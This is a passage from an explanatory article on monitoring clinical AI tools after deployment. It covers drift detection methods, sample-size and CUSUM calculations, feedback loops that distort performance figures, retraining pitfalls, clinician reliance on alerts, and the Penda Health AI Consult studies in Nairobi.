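The last row counts only hospitals that did these things for most or all of their models. It also includes hospitals with simpler statistical models, which may explain why its figures are lower. Of the hospitals in that row, 32.6% did none of the three for most of their models.

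These figures probably overstate how well hospitals monitor their models. Only about half of the hospitals contacted answered Everson and colleagues' survey, and they reported on themselves. A hospital that checks AUROC once a year could also truthfully report that it monitors its models.

Unlike the other figures, the 9% figure for FDA-registered tools probably measures what manufacturers disclosed. Dolin and colleagues took it from an earlier review, probably the one in their reference list about reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI devices. Disclosure can differ from practice, because a manufacturer may monitor a device without publishing a plan, or publish a plan and never carry it out.

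Hospitals are widely adopting generative AI, the kind of tool that is hardest to monitor. In a survey of 2025 practice, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026) reports that 77% used generative AI and 66% used predictive AI. In Everson and colleagues' 2024 data, even among hospitals that did none of the three checks for most of their predictive models, 28% already had a language model built into their records.

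### What monitoring costs, and who can afford it

Monitoring takes staff time for as long as the tool is in use. IHI believes most health systems lack the staff and funding to do it comprehensively, and Keyes and colleagues say cost is a challenge for hospitals with limited resources. Large centres can build their own monitoring systems, such as the Mayo Clinic platform that Faust describes, but most smaller hospitals cannot. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals were more likely to check models locally for accuracy and bias if they had high operating margins, developed their own models or belonged to larger health systems.

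Small hospitals also have too few patients, so more money would not solve the whole problem. A hospital with a single ward like Ward 1 would need five years to see the 500 deteriorating patients that 20 such wards see in a quarter. By then, the tool, the staff and the treatments would have changed.

Pooling monitoring across hospitals could help. FAMOS is a design for a shared monitoring service, though its developers have so far tested its feasibility only in computer simulation. In a federated service, hospitals keep patient records on their own computers and share only results. Twenty small hospitals could together reach 500 deteriorating patients in a quarter, but averaging their results could hide a fault at one of them. Each hospital would still have to watch its own data feed and alert rate, which it can do cheaply and with few patients.

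Bielick and colleagues also want vendors to supply ready-made tools for local validation, and governments to pay for shared infrastructure. They question whether hospitals that cannot afford to evaluate an AI system safely should use it. That doubt seems justified for a tool that triggers urgent care, unless the developer or a larger partner agrees to monitor it. But the hospitals this would exclude often serve the patients with the least access to specialists, and some of those patients might have benefited from the tool.

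## Telling a real decline from chance and from the tool's own effects

Suppose the deterioration score caught 80% of deteriorating patients last quarter and 70% this quarter. The tool may have got worse, or the drop may be due to chance. Nurses may also have responded to the alerts so well that many of the predicted deteriorations never happened, which would lower the measured rate even though the tool was working. The hospital cannot distinguish between these explanations from the two percentages alone.

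### How many cases a verdict takes

Only patients who deteriorate count towards sensitivity, so the number of true cases limits what the hospital can learn. The usual formula for the number needed to detect a fall from p₀ to p₁ is

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% (counting errors in both directions), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. For a fall from 80% to 70%, n is about 137.

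A small hospital with three wards like Ward 1 treats 500 patients a month, of whom 25 deteriorate. It would need more than five months to collect 137 true cases. For a group one-fifth the size, such as one ethnic minority, it would need over two years. The hospital with 20 wards would need less than a month overall and about four months for the smaller group. Detecting a smaller fall, from 80% to 75%, takes about 530 true cases.

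Even these numbers are too low, because the formula assumes the original 80% is exact, but the figure on the Ward 1 label came from only 50 deteriorating patients. A hospital that has to estimate sensitivity both before and after the suspected fall needs about 290 true cases in each period.

Testing every month instead of waiting raises the risk of a false alarm. If nothing has changed, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in twelve months is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. At the small hospital, a monthly test on 25 cases would also detect a true fall to 70% only about one month in five. The hospital could hold the yearly risk of a false alarm at 5% by testing at about the 0.4% level each month, but each test would then need about 235 true cases to have the same chance of detecting the fall.

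Very large hospital groups have the opposite problem. With enough patients, a half-point drop in performance becomes statistically significant even though no nurse would notice it. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose testing whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount, which the hospital sets in advance on clinical grounds.

A language model's output can also vary by chance. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 gave a different answer to 25.5% of radiology examination questions when researchers repeated them several months later. To tell whether this was drift, one would also need to know how many answers change when somebody asks the same questions twice in one afternoon.

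### Adding up the misses

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, uses every case as it arrives instead of starting afresh each month. The hospital chooses the performance it expects (80%) and the decline it wants to catch (to 70%), and updates a running sum after each patient who deteriorates:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

Each miss adds ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, to the sum, because a miss is 1.5 times as likely at 70% sensitivity as at 80%. Each catch adds ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.13. If the sum starts at zero and the cases are a miss, a catch, two misses and a catch, it moves to 0.41, 0.27, 0.68, 1.08 and then 0.95. At 80% sensitivity, catches tend to bring the sum back to zero, while at 70% it tends to rise.

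The hospital investigates when the sum crosses a limit. With a limit of 3.5, nine misses in a row would be enough to trigger an investigation. If the tool still caught 80% of true cases, it would set off a false alarm about once in 1,200 true cases on average, or once in four years at the small hospital. If sensitivity fell to 70%, the alarm would come after a little over 90 true cases, or less than four months.

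The same limit would be too low for the larger hospital, which sees 2,000 true cases a year and would have a false alarm about every seven months. Raising the limit to 5 would reduce false alarms to about one every three years and still catch the decline within a month. Copying another hospital's limit is therefore a mistake unless the two see similar numbers of cases.

The chart also needs a reliable baseline. *ClinGuard* (2026), a design for supervising clinical AI, compares live performance with a baseline from silent running and resets that baseline whenever the model, its policies or the care pathway changes. Without this reset, a deliberate change of threshold could look like a decline in performance.

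The floor at zero stops a long good spell from hiding a later decline, but it also means that a false alarm will eventually occur. A sequential test limits that risk. If the hospital removes the floor and keeps adding the same weights, the chance that the sum ever reaches ln 20, or 3.0, is at most 5% as long as sensitivity stays at 80% or better, however often anyone checks. However, this test is slower to detect a decline that starts late. After 200 cases at 80%, the sum would average about −5, and if sensitivity then fell to 70%, the sum would need nearly 300 more cases to reach 3.0.

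Another approach is to spread the permitted risk of false alarms over time. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, generate many artificial histories in which performance never changes, then set a limit for each moment so that only the permitted share of those histories has crossed a limit by then. In their simulations, the actual rate of false alarms exceeded the 10% target when the hospital had little starting data, and approached the target as the starting sample grew.

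These guarantees cover only one chart. A hospital that runs separate charts for 20 wards, several age groups and a dozen tools will still get many false alarms. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that limit the proportion of alarms that are false, which is more realistic than trying to eliminate false alarms.

### When the inputs change

Many teams watch the inputs while they wait for confirmed outcomes. A common measure is the population stability index, which compares the share of patients in each band of a variable now (aᵢ) with the share in an earlier period (eᵢ):

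PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ ÷ eᵢ)

Suppose 30% of patients in the silent run were under 50, 40% were 50 to 69, and 30% were 70 or over. The shares are now 20%, 40% and 40%. The youngest band contributes 0.041, the middle band 0 and the oldest 0.029, for a total of 0.07. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a value below 0.1 is unremarkable and one above 0.25 is a large change.

The rule does not account for sample size. If a ward sorts 100 recent patients and 500 earlier ones into ten bands, the index will average about 0.11 even when nothing has changed. Testing many inputs makes false alarms more likely. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a study using a related index, the largest value across 22 inputs sometimes crossed the alarm limit through sampling noise alone, and the alerts did not track the true size of the drift.

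*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, notes that real changes in a model's inputs do not always affect its performance. A shift toward older patients need not cause errors if the model already handles older patients well, and a change in a variable that the model barely uses can reduce performance only slightly.

*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli provider, uses to predict which chronically ill patients will need hospital care, so that nurses can contact them first. In mid-2023 the monitoring system detected a shift in one of the model's 48 inputs, the latest result of a blood test called lactate dehydrogenase. The paper presents this as a change that would otherwise have degraded the model. This was worth investigating, but a shift in one input does not by itself show that nurses were calling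 the wrong patients. Clalit could check that by rescoring the same patients with the old distribution of results and counting how many change position on the nurses' list.

Conversely, an accuracy figure can look reassuring while decisions get worse. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. Its AUROC was 0.860 in the 2016–2017 training data and averaged 0.875 over the next six years. Yet the average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42, with most of the deterioration between 2020 and 2022. The starting error of 0.04 makes the model look better than it was, because it comes from the data used to train it. Even so, a bed manager who relied on the AUROC would have missed the problem. The hospital should monitor errors in the quantity its staff use,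 which here is the number of beds.

### Looking for decline without confirmed outcomes

A better early warning would respond only to changes that make the model worse. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method designed to do this. It looks for patients for whom slightly different versions of a model would give different predictions.

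The developer builds the model so that its last layer produces a range of plausible predictions for each patient, from which D3M can draw many alternative sets of predictions. Before release, D3M takes repeated samples of familiar patients and records, for each sample, the largest disagreement between any alternative set and the model's main predictions. After release, it measures the same disagreement for new patients and raises an alarm if the result is higher than in, say, 90% of the familiar samples. This check needs neither the new patients' outcomes nor the original training data, which a hospital may be unable to keep.

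Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets on which models were known to perform worse, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%. The figures show how often each method detected the decline.

| Test data | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 20 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Best other method, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 98% |
| Everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 83% |
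| Lymph-node slides from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% | 96% |

The heart disease results had a standard deviation of 33 points between runs at 50 cases, so a hospital could not rely on a single small batch. No rival method was best in every test either. The one that detected 98% of the heart disease declines detected only 4% of those in photographs.

The more relevant test used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. The patients changed over later half-years, but a model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy. D3M rarely raised an alarm in those periods, and its advantage over the other methods was that it raised fewer false ones. When the team instead trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, accuracy clearly fell, and D3M and the other methods all detected the drop.

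Its guarantees assume that disagreement rises when errors do. Suppose a new treatment halves the risk for patients with a certain pattern of readings. Their readings and the model's scores stay the same, so any measure based only on inputs and scores will too, however wrong the scores have become. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) likewise argues that monitoring without outcomes can work but has structural blind spots. A hospital that buys a closed product also cannot add the special last layer itself.

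Monitoring that waits for outcomes can also miss a decline. In the mental health care simulation, which had 22 inputs, a detector that used outcomes detected the decline soon after it happened when it received them immediately. When they arrived a month late, it raised no alarm in the 20 simulated steps. It seems sensible to use a method like D3M to decide which cases to check early, and to judge accuracy from the outcomes.

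### Which patients the decline affects

A model's average performance can hide a serious decline in one group. If a hospital tested every group it could think of, it would need years to collect enough cases for some and would get false alarms from others. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIFT, a method that searches for the affected group so the hospital does not have to name it.

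The hospital first sets the smallest group and the smallest decline it wants to detect. SHIFT then uses half the records to find the group for which the model's performance seems to have declined most, and the other half to test whether that decline is real. It needs separate records for the test because a group picked for its bad results will look bad partly by chance. SHIFT also tests separately for two causes: the mix of patients within the group may have shifted towards cases where the model was always less accurate, or the same kinds of patients may now have different outcomes.

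If either test finds a decline, SHIFT checks whether a change in one or a few variables could explain it. SHIFT keeps each possible explanation unless the data contradict it. Data from few patients can rule out very few explanations, so a small hospital could be left with a long list.

In simulations with 8,000 records from each setting, SHIFT detected a change in outcomes within a small group 56% of the time, compared with 26% and 6% for two standard tests. It detected a change in patient mix 94% of the time, compared with 46% for the better of the two standard tests.

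Singh and colleagues then applied SHIFT to a model for predicting unplanned readmissions, which they moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital (one that serves many poor and uninsured patients). Average accuracy fell by 6.1%, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency department visits, and the team found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records in different ways. Correcting this data error was a better solution than retraining the model. After the correction, changes in patient mix no longer caused a significant decline in any group.

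In another case, a model that predicted public health insurance coverage lost 13.7% of its accuracy between Nebraska and Louisiana. Updating it only for the group and variables that SHIFT identified gave an overall AUROC of 0.748, versus 0.730 for retraining on everyone. The intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that the narrower update is better, but it suggests that a hospital can help one group without replacing the whole model.

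Both cases compare two places rather than one place over time, and SHIFT needs confirmed outcomes from both places. The three-ward hospital would take 16 months to treat 8,000 patients.

### How a useful tool can look broken

The deterioration score is meant to change patient outcomes, which we have so far treated as reliable evidence. Suppose staff on Ward 1 respond well and prevent half of the 40 deteriorations that the tool flags in every 1,000 patients.

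| Per 1,000 patients | Without any response | After staff prevent half |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged patients who do not | 95 | 115 |
| Missed patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

Measured sensitivity and positive predictive value have both fallen sharply, even though twenty patients are better off. The drop would count as a breach under the sample monitoring plan and would trigger an alarm on the CUSUM chart. If staff prevented every deterioration that the tool flagged, both measured values would be zero.

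Calibration also suffers because patients with high scores receive the most attention. Fewer of them deteriorate than the scores imply, so the calibration slope falls below 1. Kopanitsa found falling slopes in all four live tools and linked them to missing and late data. Successful treatment would also lower the slope, so a falling slope alone doesn't show that a tool people act on has become worse at estimating untreated risk.

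A tool's own effects can also make it look more accurate than it is. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) warns that a hospital may be more likely to readmit emergency patients because a model has already called them high-risk. The deterioration score has the same weakness, because it defines deterioration as an unplanned transfer to intensive care. If alerts prevented nothing but led doctors to transfer ten patients who would have been fine on the ward, the records would show 50 correct flags among 135. Positive predictive value would rise to 37% and sensitivity to 83%.

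### How a harmful tool can look accurate

It is more disturbing when a poor prognosis leads staff to withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare patients side effects, so it treats only those who a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for people with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the people it would have helped.

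Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital used to treat everyone, and that 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 of 100 with fast-growing ones survived at least six months. After it stops treating the fast-growing tumours, only 20 of those 100 patients survive that long. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, and its AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75. A monitoring dashboard tracking AUROC would show an improvement even though 20 more people had died within six months.

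Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC means in a deliberately simple setting, where the hospital used to treat everybody or nobody and the model divides patients into two groups:

| Before the model | With the model | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | Treat those at high risk of a bad outcome | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody treated | Treat only those at high risk of a bad outcome | Benefit | Harm |
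| Nobody treated | Treat those likely to have a good outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody treated | Treat only those likely to have a good outcome | Harm | Benefit |

Managers cannot read the answer for their own ward directly from this table, because real wards already treat some patients before a model is introduced. The table does show that it is a mistake, though a common one, to take a higher AUROC as good news without checking how treatment has changed.

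Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after release, and nothing else has changed, then it has made no difference to the predicted outcome. Either staff treated people as before, or they changed treatment only for people whose outcomes the change did not affect. The paper calls such a model useless for treatment decisions, which goes too far for some tools. For example, the deterioration score might leave the number of transfers unchanged but bring them forward by six hours, and patients could survive because of it. The result is still a good reason to distrust a plan whose only test of success is that calibration stays perfect.

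### What it costs to find out

**A permanent comparison group** is the clearest way to separate a real decline from the tool's own effects. The tool scores the patients in this group, but staff don't see the scores and treat the patients as they would without the tool, so the outcomes remain a fair test of the predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that affect their own outcomes, calls this group a hold-out set and notes that setting one up can be difficult for models that predict readmission or death.

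Suppose the larger hospital, with 40,000 patients a year, withholds alerts from 10% of them. Of those 4,000 people, 200 will deteriorate, and alerts would have prevented 80 of these cases. The hospital will have the 137 true cases it needs in about eight months. Withholding alerts from a smaller group would harm fewer people each year but take longer to reach 137 cases, so about 55 preventable deteriorations would still occur for each assessment.

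Few ethics committees would accept a permanent comparison group, with alerts withheld, for a tool already known to prevent half of the deteriorations it flags. The more deteriorations a tool prevents, the more it distorts its own performance figures and the more harm withholding its alerts would do. A permanent group is easiest to defend while the benefit is uncertain. Once the benefit is established, a hospital could limit the group to patients with scores just above the alert threshold, where an alert is least likely to help, though it would then learn nothing about higher scores.

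Randomly giving some staff or wards the tool tests instead whether patients do better with it, and van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best way to show that a release is safe. Such trials are expensive, however, and *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, points out that they typically take at least a year and may end after the model they tested is out of date.

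**Modelling the treatment** avoids withholding anything. It estimates what would have happened to treated patients without treatment, using the outcomes of similar patients whom staff did not treat. Suppose 100 patients trigger an alert, of whom 50 have falling blood pressure and 50 are stable. Nurses treat 40 of those with falling blood pressure, and 5 of the remaining 10 deteriorate. They treat 10 of the stable patients, and 4 of the remaining 40 deteriorate. Among all untreated patients, 9 of 50 deteriorated, or 18%. But each untreated patient with falling blood pressure represents 5 patients in that group, and each untreated stable patient represents 1.25. Weighted this way, the results suggest that 30 of the 100 would have deteriorated without treatment, so the tool's true positive predictive value is still 30%.

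This works only if the record contains everything that influenced both the nurses' choices and the outcomes. If nurses also treated patients because they looked grey, and nobody recorded that, the answer will be wrong and there will be no way to tell from the data. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of going untreated. Feng and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that this is less likely to be true the more accurate the model is. If staff treat 99 in 100 patients of a certain kind, the untreated patient is counted 100 times, so one unusual case can greatly change the result.

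The same paper compares ways of monitoring a readmission model in 12 simulated situations. A chart that ignored the effects of treatment raised an alarm fastest when the decline affected everyone, but it was among the slowest in some other situations. Randomising treatment helped mainly when performance had changed for the option that staff rarely chose, so it was not always better than modelling treatment. The quickest method that accounted for treatment checked for any group with overconfident risk estimates. A clinician would find that harder to interpret than a fall in positive predictive value, but a few months' warning might justify the difficulty.

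**Checking only untreated patients** is the simplest remedy. Their outcomes show what happens without intervention, but most of them have low scores, so overall accuracy in this group can mislead, as the 18% in the example did. Feng and colleagues showed in 2022 that a hospital can still check calibration in this group by testing whether patients with a given score deteriorate as often as they used to. This is valid if the score and other recorded factors explain who goes untreated. It can also be valid if untreated patients are healthier than their scores suggest, provided that the difference stays constant. In that case the hospital can still detect a change in calibration, although its estimate of the level will be wrong.

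They tried this on past records from 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia. Patients who had received at least two anti-nausea drugs counted as treated. The chart was fairly sensitive, with a false-alarm rate of 20%, but it did not raise an alarm until late 2020, about half a year after the estimated start of the change in May. The alarm was plausible because the pandemic had changed who was having surgery and the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave the drugs.

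The method can be slow to detect a decline where it is most needed. In simulations, detection took much longer when staff treated almost everyone above a threshold and the model had declined mainly for high-risk patients, because hardly any of those patients remained untreated. A ward where staff almost always follow the model's recommendations would have the same problem.

Before doing any of this, a hospital might want to know whether its tool affects outcomes enough to matter. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a yes-or-no test for this that involves intervening on a set number of cases. A deployer can repeat one version of the test as conditions change. This test, too, requires someone to alter what happens to real cases.

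The easiest step is to keep better records. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Akhil Vaid, who led a study of these effects, recommending that health systems promptly start tracking the people affected by predictions. For the deterioration score, that means storing each score, whether anyone saw the alert, and what they did next. These records don't remove the bias, but a hospital needs them to tell which patients were untreated and to estimate how often staff act.

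### Why retraining can make things worse

When a tool's performance figures fall, retraining it on recent data can introduce errors if staff have been acting on its output, because the data include the effects of their actions. Suppose patients with certain readings have a 16% chance of deteriorating. This is above the 10% alert threshold, so nurses get an alert, and their care halves the risk to 8%. A model retrained on these patients estimates their risk at 8% and stops raising alerts. Nurses then stop giving the extra care, the risk returns to 16%, and the next retraining brings the alerts back. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk had the same fault, but here the tool's own alerts led to the misleading data.

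Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated the use of predictive models on 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston to estimate how much a model's use can degrade its later performance. They varied how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. After a single retraining, a model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity with sensitivity held at 90%. On a ward, that would mean many more false alarms for the same number of correctly predicted deaths.

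Models can also distort one another's data. A mortality model that the team built after a kidney-injury model was in use lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, because treatment prompted by the kidney model had changed which patients died. When both models were in use together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A hospital with several tools could therefore see one decline after it switches on another, even if neither is faulty.

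The ranges are wide because the results depend on how clinicians respond, and hospitals rarely know this in advance. The results come from simulations that covered only yes-or-no predictions from intensive-care records. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that preserved performance in every situation.

Retraining can improve a model. In the study of emergency admissions, retraining every six months raised the average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining every three months brought no further gain. But the study was a simulation on past records, in which no one had acted on the model's predictions. The hospital with the deterioration score should retrain on outcomes that the alerts could not have affected, such as those from the silent run or a comparison group, or include the treatment in the model. It should also run the new version silently beside the old one and look closely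 at patients whose scores drop below the threshold in the new version, because some of them may be safe only while the alerts continue.

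## How people act on the advice

A hospital that records what nurses do after each alert can find out whether they make better decisions with the tool than without it. It can't learn this from the model's accuracy alone, because nurses may ignore good advice or catch bad advice.

### From the model's accuracy to the decision's

Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice on 1,000 cases and is right in 900 of them. If users always followed it, 90% of their decisions would be right. In practice they sometimes override it, which means deciding not to follow its output. The result then depends on two rates, the share of right advice that users follow (R) and the share of wrong advice that they follow (W):

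share of right decisions = p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − W)

where p is the share of advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means a high R and a low W. Two invented wards use the same tool:

| Per 1,000 cases | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong advice rejected, of 100 | 80 | 12 |
| Right advice rejected, of 900 | 40 | 108 |
| Right decisions | 940 | 804 |

Nurses in Wards A and B both override 12% of the tool's advice, but their overrides improve decisions in Ward A and worsen them in Ward B. A manager who saw only the override rate would miss this difference.

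To do better than an accurate tool alone, users must be very selective about which advice they reject. At 90% accuracy, they must be more than nine times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, because right advice is nine times as common. At 99% accuracy, that ratio must exceed 99.

To measure R and W, someone must judge which advice was right, and confirmed outcomes are not always enough. An alert that asks a nurse to examine a patient may be sensible even if the patient turns out to be fine. Reviewers should judge the advice by what was known at the time. They should sample the advice that users followed as well as the advice they overrode, because reviewing only overrides would miss wrong advice that users accepted.

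Users can also make mistakes when the tool raises no alert. Psychologists distinguish omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it, from commission errors, in which someone acts on a wrong flag. Both are forms of automation bias, which means accepting a tool's output despite good reason to reject it.

Averages can also hide differences between nurses. If a ward follows 80% of right advice, every nurse may be following four out of five correct alerts, or four nurses may be following all of them while a fifth nurse follows none. The hospital would need to fix the alerts in the first case and talk to one nurse in the second. If R and W rise together over time, staff are probably checking less. If both fall, staff may be losing trust in the tool or suffering from alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring alerts after too many unhelpful ones.

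### AI Consult's slow start in Kenya

Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi rely on clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. In February 2024 Penda gave them a language model that commented on a visit when they clicked a button. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, the officers used it in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice.

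The second version, from January 2025, runs without a click. Whenever a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a coloured signal. Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave the decision unchanged.

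Much of the design work went into preventing alert fatigue. In early tests, red alerts appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history that Penda's clinicians could not realistically fill, so the team relaxed the criteria. Acknowledging one red alert could also trigger another check before the clinician had finished typing, causing a cycle of pop-ups. Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

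On 30 January 2025 Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics and ran it silently for the rest. Penda could compare the two groups on what it called the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last signal in any category was red. If a clinician fixed the problem behind a red signal, the next signal would normally be yellow or green.

At the start, this rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were leaving about as many problems unresolved as those who could not. Without the silent group, Penda might have credited the tool with every visit that went from red to green, although some clinicians would have completed their notes anyway.

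Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, so it looked for other reasons why clinicians were not acting on them. Clinicians might not have seen the alerts, might not have read them, or might have read them and disagreed, and each problem needs a different remedy. Staff watched clinicians at work and found that one cause was the tool's slowness. Response times had grown as more clinicians used the tool at once, so engineers rewrote the code to return an answer in under three seconds on average. Some clinicians also wrote up their visits late, when the patient might already have collected the medicine. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that clinicians often ignored red alerts because they did not know how important the alerts were.

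From March, Penda worked to change clinicians' habits. Respected colleagues in each clinic, known as peer champions, explained how they used the tool and coached others every week. Managers discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care, and taught clinicians to write notes during the visit. Each clinician received their own left-in-red rate and their rank among colleagues, which surprised many of them. Penda publicly recognised those who did well.

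The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the silent group. Coaching probably contributed to the drop, but nobody can say how much, because Penda was also making the software faster and more reliable, and no group received the improved tool without the coaching.

Ranking clinicians against their colleagues evidently did not work for everyone. The tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates went from leaving 20% or less of visits in red to leaving none. Among clinicians with the highest rates, the rates rose again towards the end, and the paper suggests that these clinicians were generally disengaged.

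### Fewer errors in the notes

The same paper compares the quality of care in the two groups. It reports a total of 39,849 visits, but its tables add up to 39,579. Two digits were probably swapped, since OpenAI's announcement gives 20,859 visits for the group with the tool and the tables give 20,589. The error does not affect the main results, which come from a random sample of 5,666 visits that 108 physicians rated without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

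| Type of error | Reduction, main period | 95% interval | Reduction, first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% | 17% |
| Tests ordered | 10% | 1% to 19% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 6% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 4% |

In the main period, the tool prevented about six diagnostic errors and seven treatment errors per 100 visits. In the first month, both reductions were small enough to be due to chance. Anyone who ended the evaluation in February could have concluded that the tool did little for either diagnosis or treatment.

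OpenAI had a large stake in the outcome. It supplied the model, funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. Several authors also worked there. Random assignment and blinded rating protect against some kinds of bias, but they do not replace independent analysis.

Ratings based on clinical notes can also mislead. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their typical note was 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who had always asked about fever but only started recording it when prompted would appear to have improved. This may partly explain why history-taking errors fell most. When OpenAI's own models rated the notes, they found a 19% to 22% reduction in treatment errors, which was larger than the reduction physicians found. The paper acknowledges that these models may favour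 notes written to satisfy a similar model.

The left-in-red rate has a similar weakness, because it relies on the model's own assessments. The physicians' ratings offer a check on it. The physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits whose last diagnosis signal was red and 21% of those that ended green. For tests, however, error rates were about 30% whatever the colour of the last signal. A clinic that rewarded its staff for clearing red alerts about tests might therefore increase testing without improving care.

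Notes were better with the tool, but visits took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. In routine follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the rollout, including reports of one death in each group. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician for whom the tool was running silently. The tool had raised several red alerts that nobody saw. In the other group, an infant with low oxygen died early in the first month. The tool had recommended oxygen, but red alerts were not yet reliably visible and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them. The alerts might have saved either patient, but there are too few cases to estimate how often that would happen.

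### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

A more independent trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

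The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjustment, the result leaned towards the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a value below 1 favours the tool.

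The likeliest explanation is that the two groups saw patients at different clinics. The trial randomised clinicians without balancing the groups within each clinic. At Zimmerman, the largest, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than others, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the raw totals partly compare clinics. An invented example shows how this can reverse a result:

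| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 failures in 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 in 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 in 400 (0.75%) | 10 in 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 in 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 in 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic but looks harmful when the clinics are combined, because most of its patients were at the clinic where failure was more common. The trial's analysis adjusts for differences between clinics and between clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but their estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which is consistent with this explanation. However, their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

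The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it still does not show a benefit, because the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial was large enough to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, but not a reduction of a quarter. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference (Michigan Public, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026).

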